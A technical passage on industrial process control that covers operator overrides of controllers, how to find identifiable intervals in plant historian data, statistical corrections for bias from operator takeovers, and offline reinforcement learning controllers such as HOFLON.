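The square root is 0.532, and 1.96 times that is 1.043. To convert back from logarithms, we divide and multiply 2.8 by e^1.043, or 2.84, so the interval runs from 0.99 to 7.95. The data are compatible with anything from no improvement to a nearly eightfold one.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller count, which contributes 1/5 to the sum, compared with 1/12 from the larger one, so another year of records from the old version would not help much. The engineers need more hours on the new version, and the better it is, the more slowly its overrides accumulate. With four times the hours on both versions and the same rates, the counts would be 48 and 20 and the interval would shrink to 1.66–4.72. The new version would have to run for 2,800 hours, or nearly four months.

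The formula cannot be used when a count is zero, because it would divide by zero. In that case, the true rate is below about 3 divided by the time observed, with 95% confidence. The 35 days without a takeover at Yokkaichi are therefore compatible with a long-run rate of up to one takeover every 12 days.

### Overrides come in clusters

In practice, overrides are not independent, because one unannounced change can lead to a string of interventions. Desborough and Miller describe a typical scenario in which a night operator changes a controller's gain while running the plant for maximum throughput, and nobody tells the day operator, who is trying to save energy. When alarms start coming in, the day operator puts the loop in manual and has to keep adjusting it by hand for the rest of the shift.

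Crews on different shifts can also handle the same problem differently, which is why AIChE advises engineers to interview operators from several shifts. A crew that likes manual control may account for most of a month's overrides, and it will add more when it is next on shift.

Process events have a similar effect. AIChE notes that operators in ethylene plants commonly put loops in manual during furnace swaps and dryer switches. They also tend to do so when critical loops run near a constraint and after large changes in production rate, according to *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights* (Nash, 2020). A single upset can affect several loops at once and recur an hour after it appears to have ended.

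Clustered overrides provide less information than the same number of independent ones. To allow for this, an analyst can count the overrides in each shift and divide the variance of those counts by their mean. The ratio is near 1 for independent overrides at a constant rate. If it is larger, the analyst multiplies the square root in the interval formula by the square root of the ratio. For example, if overrides always came in pairs, the ratio would be 2, the 12 overrides would provide only as much information as six independent ones, and the interval for the two controller versions would widen from 0.99–7.95 to 0.64–12.2.

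Even this correction is rough, because the first version's 600 hours amount to fifty 12-hour shifts, most of them without an override, so the variance is uncertain too. If an upset spans neighboring shifts, days or weeks are a better unit for counting than shifts. Differences between crews are harder to average out, because a site with four crews still has only four after a year of data.

### Industry figures

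The best-known figure for loops in manual dates from 1993, when David Ender, president of the control firm Techmation, wrote that a typical plant ran more than 30% of its PID controllers in manual. Nash calls the findings anecdotal and explains that Ender drew on projects at hundreds of plants but had neither today's data historians nor software for analyzing large numbers of loops. Buckbee later repeated 30% as typical in *How Does Your Control System Measure Up?* without citing a source.

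Around 2000, Desborough and Miller of the automation supplier Honeywell had data on 26,000 PID controllers from many industries. They classed 36% as open loop, meaning the controller was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the data. This category is broader than Ender's. They also write in the same paper that operators had taken almost 30% of the loops out of automatic control.

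The best more recent figure is Nash's own count from 116 plants, which found that 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside normal mode and another 5% were outside it occasionally. Control has probably improved since 1993, but the plants were customers of Control Station, the company Nash runs, which sells loop-monitoring software. Plants that pay to monitor their loops may well keep more of them in automatic than others do. Rockwell Automation's *How Cargill Achieves Sustainable Process Optimization* reports that one such customer, the food company Cargill, keeps its controllers in normal mode more than 95% of the time at the sites that use the software.

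Control Station has since expanded its dataset. Rice (2026), in *Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line*, describes an analysis of tens of thousands of loops at nearly 200 plants but does not report the share of loops in manual. Control Station's *Overall Controller Effectiveness (OCE) Calculator* displays 73.9% for time in normal mode and cites data from more than 150 plants. It does not state whether that number is an average, so it would be unwise to use it as one.

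The usual uptime figures for advanced controllers date from 2002. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites an article from that spring for average uptimes of 86% in a Shell survey and 77% in a study of ethylene plants by Solomon, a benchmarking firm. Newer industry averages are hard to find. Solomon has studied process control more broadly since 2016, including advanced controllers, but its *PCS Study Value and Participation Grow with Client and Partner Feedback* gives no uptime figure. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* treats utilization below 80% as low and mentions companies that had activated or optimized fewer than 10% of their installed controllers, but a consultancy's examples cannot replace a survey.

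It is also unclear which hours and which controllers the surveys behind the two old averages counted. This could matter a good deal, since Oil & Gas Journal estimates that a quarter of MPC applications fail within months of commissioning and another 40% within about three years. A survey that dropped abandoned controllers would overstate how much of the installed technology was in use. An uptime survey would also count clamped controllers as running. Desborough and Miller estimated that up to 30% of MPCs were inoperative and that operators had clamped a similar number until they were effectively inoperative.

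## Finding usable data in plant records with manual periods

Time in manual lowers a loop's score for normal operation, but it can include some of the most useful hours in the historian for modeling the process. Those hours are hard to find because most plant records, manual or automatic, contain very little information about how the process responds to its inputs.

### What each mode reveals

To learn how steam affects the bottom temperature, a model needs data in which the steam moved for some reason other than the temperature. This happens in manual when the operator moves the valve far enough and often enough, and in automatic when somebody changes the setpoint and the controller moves the steam to follow it. Control engineers call this movement excitation. A process is identifiable from a set of data if the data can distinguish the right model from the other candidates.

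Long stretches in either manual or automatic mode can be nearly useless. If the valve stays at 45% all night in manual, the temperature may vary with the feed, but the record doesn't show what more steam would have done. In automatic with a constant setpoint, the steam flow keeps changing, so the record looks more informative than it is. *An Algorithm for Finding Process Identification Intervals from Normal Operating Data* (Bittencourt, Isaksson and colleagues, 2015) explains that such data can identify a process only if the controller is complex enough relative to the model, which a PID controller rarely is. In their experience, fitting a model to data with a constant setpoint "very rarely leads to useful models", even simple ones.

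### How feedback distorts a simple fit

Suppose the bottom temperature settles according to

y = g·u + d

where y and u are the deviations of the temperature and the steam flow from their normal values, and d is the effect of everything else, such as a colder feed. The gain g is what we want to know. Let its true value be 2 kelvin per t/h. The naive approach is to plot temperature against steam and fit a straight line. With plenty of data, the slope of that line is

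slope = g + cov(u, d) ÷ var(u)

The second term is zero only if the steam moves independently of the disturbance, but feedback makes the steam respond to it. A purely proportional controller with a constant setpoint applies u = −K·y. If K is 1 t/h per kelvin, every point lies on a line with a slope of −1, and the model predicts that more steam cools the column. The fit recovers the controller's rule instead of the column's behavior, and more data of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise. With an integral term, the temperature would return to its setpoint after each disturbance and the slope would be zero.

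Setpoint changes reduce the bias. If they are independent of the disturbances and have variance σr², compared with σd² for the disturbances, then

slope = g − (g + 1/K) × σd² ÷ (σr² + σd²)

When the setpoint changes are typically three times as large as the disturbances, the slope is 2 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.7, which is close to the true value.

Switching to manual does not remove the problem if the operator also responds to the process. Suppose the operator sees colder feed coming and adds just enough steam to offset it. The temperature stays the same even though the steam changed, so the fitted model shows no effect from steam. If the operator also makes unrelated moves of about the same size, the fitted slope rises to 1, which is half the true value. Planned step tests avoid this because an engineer chooses the moves in advance. Ordinary manual data are less reliable, and a skilled operator can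 leave worse data than a clumsy one. The choice of when to switch to manual adds a separate bias that needs its own correction.

A dynamic model can do better than a straight line because it can use past temperatures to predict part of the disturbance. Bittencourt and colleagues show that the remaining bias depends on how much the model's description of the disturbance differs from the real one. But no model can account for something the operator saw that the historian did not record.

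### An algorithm for selecting intervals

Years of data for hundreds of loops are too much to search by hand. Bittencourt and colleagues' algorithm needs the setpoint, controller output, measurement and mode of each loop. It scales the first three to their ranges, then applies five tests, starting with the one that takes the least computation. The thresholds below are those the researchers used on a real plant.

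1. **Mode.** The loop must have stayed in the same mode for at least 40 samples.
2. **Movement.** The valve position (in manual) or the setpoint (in automatic) must have moved by more than 0.2% of its range since the interval began.
3. **Response.** The standard deviation of the measurement must exceed 0.125% of its range.
4. **Solvability.** The equations for fitting a model must have a stable solution, so that small errors in the data do not cause large errors in the fit.
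5. **Effect.** A fitted model must show that the input helps to predict the measurement.

For the last test, the algorithm predicts the measurement from ten filtered versions of the input and ten past measurements:

ŷ(k) = b₁ũ₁(k) + … + b₁₀ũ₁₀(k) + a₁y(k−1) + … + a₁₀y(k−10)

The filtered inputs ũ come from Laguerre filters. The first filter smooths the input, and each later one delays the smoothed signal a little more. The model can therefore represent a long delay without anyone estimating it first. For a level loop, where the measurement keeps rising as long as more flows in than out, the algorithm adds up the input over time before filtering it.

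The score for an interval is

s = b̂ᵀ Σ⁻¹ b̂

where b̂ contains the ten fitted input coefficients and Σ is their estimated covariance. If the input had no effect, s would exceed 23.2 only 1% of the time. The algorithm keeps intervals that pass this threshold and ranks them by their highest score. Because it recalculates the score at every sample, chance alone will let through more than 1% of the uninformative intervals.

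The fifth test catches cases that the others miss. In one temperature loop in manual, the valve hardly moved while an outside disturbance changed the temperature considerably. The interval passed the first four tests but failed the fifth. However, a high score does not prove that the input caused the response. If an operator adds steam before colder feed reaches the thermometer, the steam helps predict the temperature partly because both depend on the feed.

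### How much data survived

Bittencourt and colleagues ran the algorithm on 37 months of data from 195 loops at a chemical plant, recorded every 15 seconds. The search took less than three hours on a desktop computer and kept about 1.45% of the samples. About three-quarters of the automatic intervals failed because they had no large enough setpoint change.

| Loop type | Loops | Manual intervals kept | Automatic intervals kept |
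|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 58 | 460 | 39,141 |
| Level | 54 | 616 | 146 |
| Temperature | 50 | 72 | 41 |
| Pressure | 26 | 312 | 47 |
| Density | 7 | 425 | 102 |

Flow loops account for nearly all the surviving data because their setpoints changed often. Only about 0.02% of the data from the other 137 loops survived. The 50 temperature loops together had about 33 usable hours in more than three years.

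Outside the flow loops, the algorithm kept 1,425 manual intervals and 336 automatic ones. Deleting all manual periods before training would have removed most of the usable data on these slower loops. Some of the manual intervals came from planned experiments, though, so fewer than 1,425 came from ordinary manual operation.

The algorithm found every interval in which the plant's control group was known to have run planned step experiments, and the resulting models were very similar to the group's own. This is good evidence that the algorithm can find planned steps. Bittencourt and colleagues do not report a similar comparison for intervals from ordinary operation, where an operator's moves may be responses to a disturbance.

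The algorithm is designed for tuning PID loops, so it considers one input and one output at a time and assumes a linear process. A controller that moves steam and reflux together also needs data on how the two interact, which fewer intervals will show.

### Condition numbers and newer methods

The method that Shardt and Huang describe in *Data Quality Assessment for System Identification* does not require setpoint changes. It first divides the record wherever the process itself seems to have changed, and then tests each segment with a condition number:

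η = largest eigenvalue of AᵀA ÷ smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA

Each row of A contains the past inputs and outputs that the model uses for one prediction. A large η means that very different parameter values would fit the data almost equally well. Engineers often accept a segment if η is below 10,000.

With a proportional controller, a constant setpoint and no delay, the steam columns of A are the temperature columns multiplied by −K, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero and no amount of data will identify the process. A long enough delay removes this dependence because the model then pairs recent temperatures with older steam flows. The test can therefore accept some routine data that the Laguerre algorithm would ignore.

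Shardt and Huang tried their method on a steam-heated tank with a constant temperature setpoint, changing a drain valve or the tank level three times. The method placed the boundaries between segments 22 to 60 seconds after the changes, and the condition number η was between 2 and 29, far below the limit. The published coefficients imply time constants about 1.5 to 2.7 times as long as those from separate step tests, although Shardt and Huang describe the fitted models as close to the step-test models. A good condition number therefore does not guarantee an accurate model.

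Shardt and Brooks compare the two approaches in *Automated System Identification in Mineral Processing Industries*. The condition-number test requires knowing the delay and order of the process in advance. The Laguerre method requires neither, but works only where the operator's input or the setpoint moves. They applied the Laguerre method to 31 days of one-minute data from a zinc flotation unit in Australia. When they included all the variables, many of which moved together, they could extract nothing useful. Smaller selections of variables produced usable models, but these explained only 13% to 38% of the variation in zinc concentration. Shardt and Brooks consider that good enough for a rough first model to guide later plant tests, but it would be a weak basis for training a controller.

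Routine data also have to be plentiful. Durand Solis (2025), in *Effect of the Number of Samples on Parameter Bias*, simulated three simple processes under feedback with a constant setpoint and needed at least 2,000 samples for nearly unbiased estimates. At one sample per minute, the process would have to stay unchanged for 33 hours, although the number will vary with the process and the sampling rate.

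*Hierarchical Multilabel Segmentation for System Identification Using Historical Data* (Manikandan and Rengaswamy, 2019) describes a method that repeatedly halves the record and labels each piece for its information content and for the presence of disturbances. Separate labels are useful for manual periods, which often contain a large move and a large disturbance at the same time. The paper tests the method only on simulated systems.

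### What manual operation looks like to a learner

Data from a manual period can be good enough for fitting a model but still awkward for reinforcement learning. A controller typically adjusts the steam a little every minute, while an operator makes a few large moves at irregular times. If an operator changes the steam three times in a 12-hour shift, 717 of the 720 rows in one-minute data show no change. A learner that always copied the most common action would match the operator in 99.6% of rows without ever changing the steam.

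The rows without a move are also ambiguous. The operator may have been satisfied with the temperature, waiting to see the effect of the last move, or busy with another unit. A learner given only the current readings cannot distinguish these cases. It also needs the recent history, including the time since the last move.

*Real-world implementation of offline reinforcement learning* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), summarized by Bloor and colleagues, describes a temperature controller for an industrial dividing-wall column. Such a column has a vertical wall inside, which lets it separate three products in one shell. The researchers trained the controller on historical operating data and then fine-tuned it online at the plant. Two parts of its design suited plant records with manual periods. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates a value for each action on a fixed list, matched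 an operator's stepwise moves, and an LSTM, a type of memory, handled the sequence of readings.

The training method, Cal-QL, builds on conservative Q-learning. A network trained on a fixed dataset may overestimate the value of an action nobody tried and so rank it highest. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimates for actions missing from the data. This matters a good deal with manual records because operators use only a small part of the valve's range in any given situation. Bloor and colleagues call the offline training successful but give no performance figures.

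In *Implementation of reinforcement learning for enhanced pressure control*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a pressure controller for a refinery's crude distillation unit on logs of several operators' manual work. The standard algorithm estimated values poorly from these logs, so they added a conservative term to it. The controller cut the time operators spent intervening by 84% and the cumulative pressure error by 12.8%. Much of the drop in intervention time presumably came from automating a manual job, so it is weak evidence of how far operators trusted the controller. The reduction in pressure error is better evidence that manual logs can be enough to train a controller.

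Having several operators may have helped, since people with different habits try different actions in similar situations. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control in Manufacturing Processes*, a study of a batch metal-forming process, found that the results depended heavily on how much the recorded policy had explored. A crew that follows one procedure closely may run the plant well but produce records with few different actions for a learner to compare.

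Some operations may have little data from automatic control to use instead. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) point out in *HOFLON* that start-ups and changes of product grade have long relied on manual operation by a few experts, many of whom are retiring.

### A checklist for plant records

None of these methods can correct a record that misstates what happened. The table lists four things to check before selecting any data.

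| Check | What can go wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mode tags | The temperature loop shows automatic while the steam-flow loop below it is in manual or its valve is at a limit | Combine the modes of all loops in the cascade, and mark periods when an output is at its limit |
| Compressed data | The historian has dropped small changes and filled the gaps with straight lines | Get the compression settings and export the stored points with their original times |
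| Sensor faults | A sensor or analyzer freezes, drifts or fails, and the controller or operator responds to the false reading | Mark bad-quality flags, flat lines and impossible jumps, and end the interval there |
| Unlogged field actions | Somebody opens a bypass or hand valve that has no sensor | Compare the data with shift logs and maintenance records, and ask the operators |

Bittencourt and colleagues note that if the mode tag is missing, engineers can usually infer the mode from the setpoint and the controller output. Engineers should check how the control system handles setpoints in manual, because many systems make the setpoint follow the measurement to avoid a jump when the controller returns to automatic. If the mode tag is wrong, this tracking looks like a long series of setpoint changes.

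Bittencourt and colleagues assume the historian stores data without compression, but many historians save space by recording a value only when it has moved by more than a set amount. If that amount is 0.5% of the range, it is four times the variation the third test is meant to detect.

Interpolation can also make an action appear to start too early. Suppose the historian stored a valve position of 40% at 01:50 and the next one, 45%, at 02:14, when the operator moved the valve. A straight line between the two shows the valve opening gradually for 24 minutes before anyone touched it. Modes, setpoints and manual valve positions should therefore keep their last stored value until the next stored value.

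A failed sensor is a common reason for switching to manual, so sensor faults deserve particular attention in data from manual periods. When the temperature sensor has failed, the valve moves may be real and well spaced, but the temperature readings are useless. Shardt and Brooks treated each failure of the output sensor as a change of mode, which kept the faulty data out of their models.

Field actions are the hardest to find because they can change the process without leaving a trace in the recorded inputs. On the heated tank, turning the hand valve on the drain from 50° to 65° raised the gain between steam and temperature from 0.74 to 1.68. A single model fitted to data from before and after the change would have been wrong for both periods. A segmentation method may show that something changed at that moment, but identifying the valve as the cause requires a log entry or a conversation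 with the operator.

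## Correcting the bias that manual periods leave in the data

Even if every entry in a plant's records is correct, the hours in automatic are not a fair sample of the controller's performance, because operators decided which hours those would be. Suppose a column's feed pump starts to fail one night. A field operator reports it by radio, and the control room takes over the steam before any measurement has changed. This takeover distorts the data in three ways:

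- It removes a difficult hour from the automatic data, which therefore come mostly from calm periods. This is selection bias.
- It ends the controller's run, so nobody finds out whether the column would have flooded. This is censoring.
- The decision depended on the radio call, which also bears on what would have happened next but is not in the historian. This is confounding.

Each problem has its own corrections, and all of them rest on assumptions about how operators decide to take over.

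### Weighting the automatic hours

Suppose upsets take up 10% of a column's hours, and operators leave the controller on in 95% of calm hours and 20% of upset hours. With the controller on, a calm hour costs 1 unit in steam and lost product, and an upset hour costs 10. The table applies these figures to 1,000 hours.

| | Calm | Upset |
|---|---|---|
| All hours | 900 | 100 |
| Hours in automatic | 855 | 20 |
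| Cost per hour in automatic | 1 | 10 |
| Weight | 1 ÷ 0.95 = 1.05 | 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 |
| Automatic hours after weighting | 900 | 100 |

The automatic data alone give a mean cost of

(855 × 1 + 20 × 10) ÷ 875 = 1.21

but a controller that always stayed on would cost

(900 × 1 + 100 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 1.9

The automatic data therefore understate by more than a third the cost of leaving the controller on. They also give a learner few examples of upsets, which make up only 2.3% of the automatic hours.

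Inverse-probability weighting corrects this bias by counting each automatic hour 1/p times, where p is the probability that the controller was on in an hour of that type. The 20 upset hours then represent all 100, and the weighted mean is 1.9. A learner can use the same weights in training.

The method works only if the records show which hours were upsets. If they don't, every automatic hour gets the same weight and the answer is 1.21 again. The upset label should come from process measurements such as feed flow and pressure, taken before any takeover. If engineers instead label an hour as an upset because the operator took over, the automatic data will contain no upsets.

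The weighted figure is also less precise than one would expect from 875 hours of data, because just 20 of those hours contribute more than half of it. If the cost of an upset hour has a standard deviation of 6, the mean of 20 independent hours has a standard error of 1.3, and the 95% interval for the overall cost is about 1.9 ± 0.26. If the 20 hours came from only four upsets and the cost hardly varied within each one, the interval would be about 1.9 ± 0.6.

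The calculation also assumes that upsets would fill 10% of hours whether the operator or the controller was in control. A controller that prolonged upsets would have a cost above 1.9.

### Bounds when the controller is never on

If operators always switch the controller off during upsets, the weight for an upset hour would be one divided by zero. The data then contain calm hours and nothing else, and the mean cost of always staying on is

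0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × c

where c is the unknown cost of an upset hour under the controller. No statistical method can recover c from these data. Engineers may still agree on limits for it. Suppose an upset hour cannot cost less than a calm one, and the interlocks would stop the column before an hour cost more than 30. The mean is then somewhere between 1.0 and 3.9, and another year of the same data would not narrow the range.

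A further assumption might raise the lower bound. Suppose manual upset hours cost 8 on average, and operators take over only when they will do at least as well as the controller. Then c is at least 8 and the lower bound rises to 1.7. But operators also take over out of habit or preference, so the plant should check this assumption against the reasons they gave for taking over.

To learn c itself, the plant has to run the controller during some upsets, either on a good simulator or on the column with the interlocks active. The plant could sensibly start with mild upsets and decide by a random draw when the controller stays on. The engineers would then know the probabilities instead of estimating them, and no hidden information could affect the choice. Severe upsets would still need bounds.

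### What the operator knew

Weighting can also give a wrong answer without warning. Suppose half of the upset hours are mild and cost 5, and half are severe and cost 15, so the average is still 10. The historian labels both as upsets, but operators hear over the radio which kind they have. They leave the controller on in 35% of the mild hours and 5% of the severe ones, which is still 20% overall.

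The automatic upset hours are now mostly mild, with a mean cost of 6.25. Weighting them by five gives a mean of 0.9 + 0.1 × 6.25 = 1.53, although the true figure is still 1.9 and the records look as complete as before.

Estimating how one controller would perform from data collected under another, or under a mixture of controller and operator, is called off-policy evaluation. The weighting example is a simple case. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that standard estimators go wrong when hidden factors influence both the action and the outcome, because they cannot separate the effects of the two. One response is sensitivity analysis, which asks how far the answer could move if hidden information had a limited influence on the decision. A common version limits that influence with a number Γ:

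1/Γ ≤ (odds of staying on, given the records and the hidden information) ÷ (odds given the records alone) ≤ Γ

In the example, the odds that the controller stays on in an upset are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. With Γ = 2, the true odds for any hour lie between 0.125 and 0.5. The weight is 1 + 1/odds, so it lies between 3 and 9 instead of exactly 5. To find the highest possible mean cost, the analyst gives the most expensive hours a weight of 9 and reduces the other weights until the average is 5 again. To find the lowest, the analyst gives the expensive hours a weight of 3. The mean cost lies between 1.48 and 1.63. With Γ = 5, the range is 1.45 to 1.93.

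*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* advises trusting an estimate if the range is narrow. That is sound only if Γ is large enough. The range for Γ = 2 is narrow but misses the true value of 1.9, because the radio calls change the odds by a factor of up to 4.75. Recorded variables can help show how large a hidden factor might be. The upset label alone shifts the odds of staying on from 19 to 0.25, a factor of 76, so a hidden factor of five is not extreme.

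Repeated decisions make the bounds much wider. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes medical applications, in sepsis care and a trial with autistic children, where comparisons between policies still held at a Γ above five if hidden information affected only one decision. If it affected every decision, the bounds became uninformative at a Γ of about 1.5. A column operator could take over at any minute, so bounds for a plant are likely to be useful only if analysts can treat a whole upset as one decision, for example because a single radio call determined whether the operator took over.

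The same reasoning can guide the choice of a controller. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) look for the policy with the best worst-case result across all the possibilities Γ allows. On a column, this would favor a controller that hands over to the operator early in conditions where the records could be misleading.

### Heckman's selection model

Economists studying wages faced a similar problem because they can observe wages only for people who work. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, proposed a correction that needs only ordinary regression methods and applied it to women's labor supply. For a controller, the correction has two steps.

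The first step models the probability that the controller is on as Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z combines recorded variables such as feed flow and the crew on shift. The second step fits the cost in automatic hours with one extra term:

expected cost, given that the controller is on = (effect of recorded conditions) + ρσ × φ(z)/Φ(z)

Here φ is the normal density, σ is the spread of the cost that the records do not explain, and ρ is the correlation between that unexplained cost and the operator's unexplained willingness to leave the controller on. If operators switch the controller off when they expect trouble, ρ is negative. The ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is 0.11 when the controller is on 95% of the time and 1.40 when it is on 20% of the time, so the correction is much larger in upsets.

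The model fails when an upset label is its only input, because the ratio then takes just two values, one for calm hours and one for upsets, and a regression cannot separate its effect from that of the upset itself. The method needs a variable that changes whether the controller is on but has no other effect on the cost.

The crew on shift might be one. Suppose crew A leaves the controller on in 30% of upset hours, at a mean cost of 7.1 per hour, and crew B in only 10%, at a mean cost of 5.6. Crew B's mean is lower because that crew leaves the controller on only in the mildest upsets. The ratio is 1.16 for crew A and 1.75 for crew B, so the observed cost falls by about 2.5 for each unit increase in the ratio. Extending the line to a ratio of zero, where the controller is always on, gives a mean cost of about 10 per upset hour.

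This estimate depends heavily on the normal distribution, because nobody has observed the other 70% of upset hours. If severity is instead spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, and each crew leaves the controller on in the mildest upsets, the same two averages imply a cost of 12.4. The crew may also be a poor choice of variable. If crew B clamps more limits or changes setpoints more often, it affects the cost directly, and the correction attributes that effect to selection. A Heckman model is therefore more useful as a check on the weighted estimate than as a replacement for it.

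### Runs that a takeover cuts short

So far, each hour has had its own cost. But some questions concern a whole run, such as how likely the controller is to go eight hours without flooding the column. If an operator takes over after three hours, that run doesn't show whether the controller would have lasted all eight without flooding it.

Suppose the true probability is 90%, and operators leave the controller alone for all eight hours in 60% of cases, regardless of how close it is to flooding. Only 54% of runs then reach eight hours in automatic without a flood. An analyst who counted every takeover as a flood would put the controller's chance at 54%. Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring*, show that the error from this mistake is

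S × (G − 1) = 0.9 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.36

where S is the probability of no flood and G the probability of no takeover. Their correction divides each completed run by G, which here restores 0.54 ÷ 0.6 = 0.9. When G is small, a few completed runs carry most of the weight and the estimate becomes unstable.

Kubota and colleagues reduce this instability by adding a model that predicts the outcome. The combined estimate is unbiased if either that model or the model of how the logged actions were chosen is correct. In both cases the model of G must also be correct, and in a plant, G describes the operators.

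The correction also assumes that, given the recorded conditions and actions, the time of the takeover is independent of the time at which the column would have flooded. A good operator violates this assumption by taking over when flooding seems close. Suppose 10 of 100 runs would flood within eight hours, and the operator takes over just in time in nine of those 10. A standard survival analysis counts only one flood and estimates the risk at about 1% instead of 10%, so the controller appears safer when operators are better at spotting trouble.

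Statisticians call such censoring informative, or nonignorable. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied its effect on off-policy evaluation in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*. An evaluation that uses only the observed steps is still valid if the recorded history fully explains why runs end early, but it can be biased if the ending also depends on the unseen next outcome. In one of their simulations, 1,000 runs of up to ten steps tended to end early when the next reward was high. Ignoring this gave a bias of −0.61, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time, compared with 90% for 500 runs, so more data made the intervals less reliable. Weighting reduced the bias to −0.02 and restored coverage to 94%. Takeovers would normally bias the result in the other direction, since operators step in when they expect things to go badly.

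The weighting in this study needs a shadow variable, a recorded quantity that helps predict the missing outcome but does not itself influence whether the run ends. On a column, a tray temperature that the historian stores but the operator's display does not show might qualify. A displayed temperature probably would not, because the operator may have acted on it.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses later states as shadow variables when only rewards are missing. This could suit a plant that skips laboratory samples during upsets, because the temperatures are still recorded and can help reconstruct the missing purity. It suits takeovers less well, because the later temperatures reflect the operator's actions.

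Wang and colleagues stress that the data alone cannot show whether the censoring is informative. Engineers have to judge this from their knowledge of the process, so a stated reason such as "pressure drop climbing" is useful evidence. Both groups tested their methods on simulations and hospital records of sepsis patients, not on plant takeovers.

### Outcomes that belong to the operator

A data historian keeps recording after an operator takes over, but the later data don't show how the controller's run would have ended. Using them as if they did can mislead a model, as a well-known example from medicine shows. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one model learned that asthma lowers the risk.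 Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. Without it, their risk would have been much higher.

A column model can make the same mistake. If operators take over promptly whenever the pressure drop is high, those periods will rarely end in flooding, and a model that ignores who was in control will learn that a high pressure drop is safe.

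Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern in data on 14,199 patients, using a model that graphs each variable's contribution. They could correct the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph. The original project had rejected its most accurate models, neural networks, because nobody could tell what else they had learned. This is a reason to have process engineers inspect how a controller's predicted risk changes with each variable, especially those that prompt takeovers.

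*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, recommends counting a task as assisted if a person stepped in, even if the robot finished it alone. A plant can likewise count a start-up as assisted if the operator rescued it and then returned it to automatic control.

### Offline reinforcement learning and missing regions

A learner trained on stored data has to rank untried actions in unrecorded conditions. Plants make this harder because they usually run within a narrow range, as Park, Shim and Lee point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Control of Complex Chemical Processes*. In their simulations, conservative Q-learning, the method used for the dividing-wall column's controller, controlled several chemical processes better than an MPC built from the same data.

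Conservative Q-learning marks down the values of unrecorded actions, whereas implicit Q-learning never estimates them. It fits a value V(x) for each state by minimizing

|τ − 1(d < 0)| × d², where d = Q(x, u) − V(x)

The term 1(d < 0) equals one when V is too high and zero otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions. With τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is too high, so V moves toward the value of the better recorded actions. The controller then learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with values above V.

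Staying close to the data can make control less accurate. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, trained controllers for a simulated polymerization reactor with implicit Q-learning and with plain imitation. They report steady offsets from the setpoint and poorer control near it. To correct this, they added a second model that adjusts each action before it reaches the reactor.

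Conservative methods keep the learner away from regions missing from the data, but they do not fill those regions in. If engineers delete all manual periods, the learner has almost no upset data to stay close to. If they keep those periods, the learner will behave in an upset roughly as the operators did, which is reasonable unless the operators relied on information the learner lacks. Conservative methods do not help in that case, because they penalize actions that are rare in the data, and a misleading action can be common.

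### HOFLON and its successor

HOFLON, a method that Durkin and colleagues developed for start-ups and changes of product grade, learns two models from past runs. One is a critic, which predicts the total future reward after an action. The other is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs recorded combinations of state and action, and does so poorly for unfamiliar ones. At each step the controller chooses the action u that maximizes

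Q(x, u) − λ₁ × (reconstruction error) − λ₂ × (change from the last action)²

The second term discourages unfamiliar actions and the third discourages abrupt ones.

The method is meant for plant logs, but the researchers tested it on simulated data. They simulated 100 start-ups of a polymerization reactor using PI controllers with randomly varied gains, which produced both good and bad results. Each run lasted 100 hours, with a decision every 30 minutes. They then compared the controllers over 100 new simulated runs.

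| Controller | Mean total reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PI controllers in the training data | 10,135 | 1,561 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 10,583 | 86 |
| HOFLON | 13,044 | 139 |

HOFLON's average also beat the best historical run, which scored 12,327. It did this by combining good actions from different runs. On a simulated paper machine changing from a 64 g/m² to a 102 g/m² grade, HOFLON again earned a higher reward than implicit Q-learning and the historical controllers. It tracked ash and moisture content more closely than they did, but basis weight somewhat less closely.

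These results are encouraging for regions missing from the data, but they don't test the biases that takeovers introduce. The training runs were complete, and the PI controllers couldn't receive information by radio, as an operator can. Real start-up logs would include runs that an operator rescued halfway. Because HOFLON's critic learns from the total reward of each run, it would credit the moves before the takeover with reward that came from the rescue.

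*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, November 2026) examined how much HOFLON depends on its penalty for unfamiliar actions. Each controller ran the reactor start-up 15 times, using five separately trained critics and three sequences of measurement noise. HOFLON completed all 15 start-ups with the penalty and failed in four without it.

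Their successor, HOFLON-sGP, replaces both models with a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted reward μ and an uncertainty σ that grows with distance from the data. The controller maximizes μ − κσ, minus the same penalty for abrupt moves. With κ = 0, which ignores the uncertainty, 13 of 15 start-ups failed. In those runs, the controller raised the coolant temperature to its limit of 400 K, although it had stayed between 340 and 344 K in the training runs. The critic had no data from that region and predicted the average reward there, which was high enough for the controller to choose it. The reactor went into thermal runaway and peaked above 550 K, about 200 K over its setpoint.

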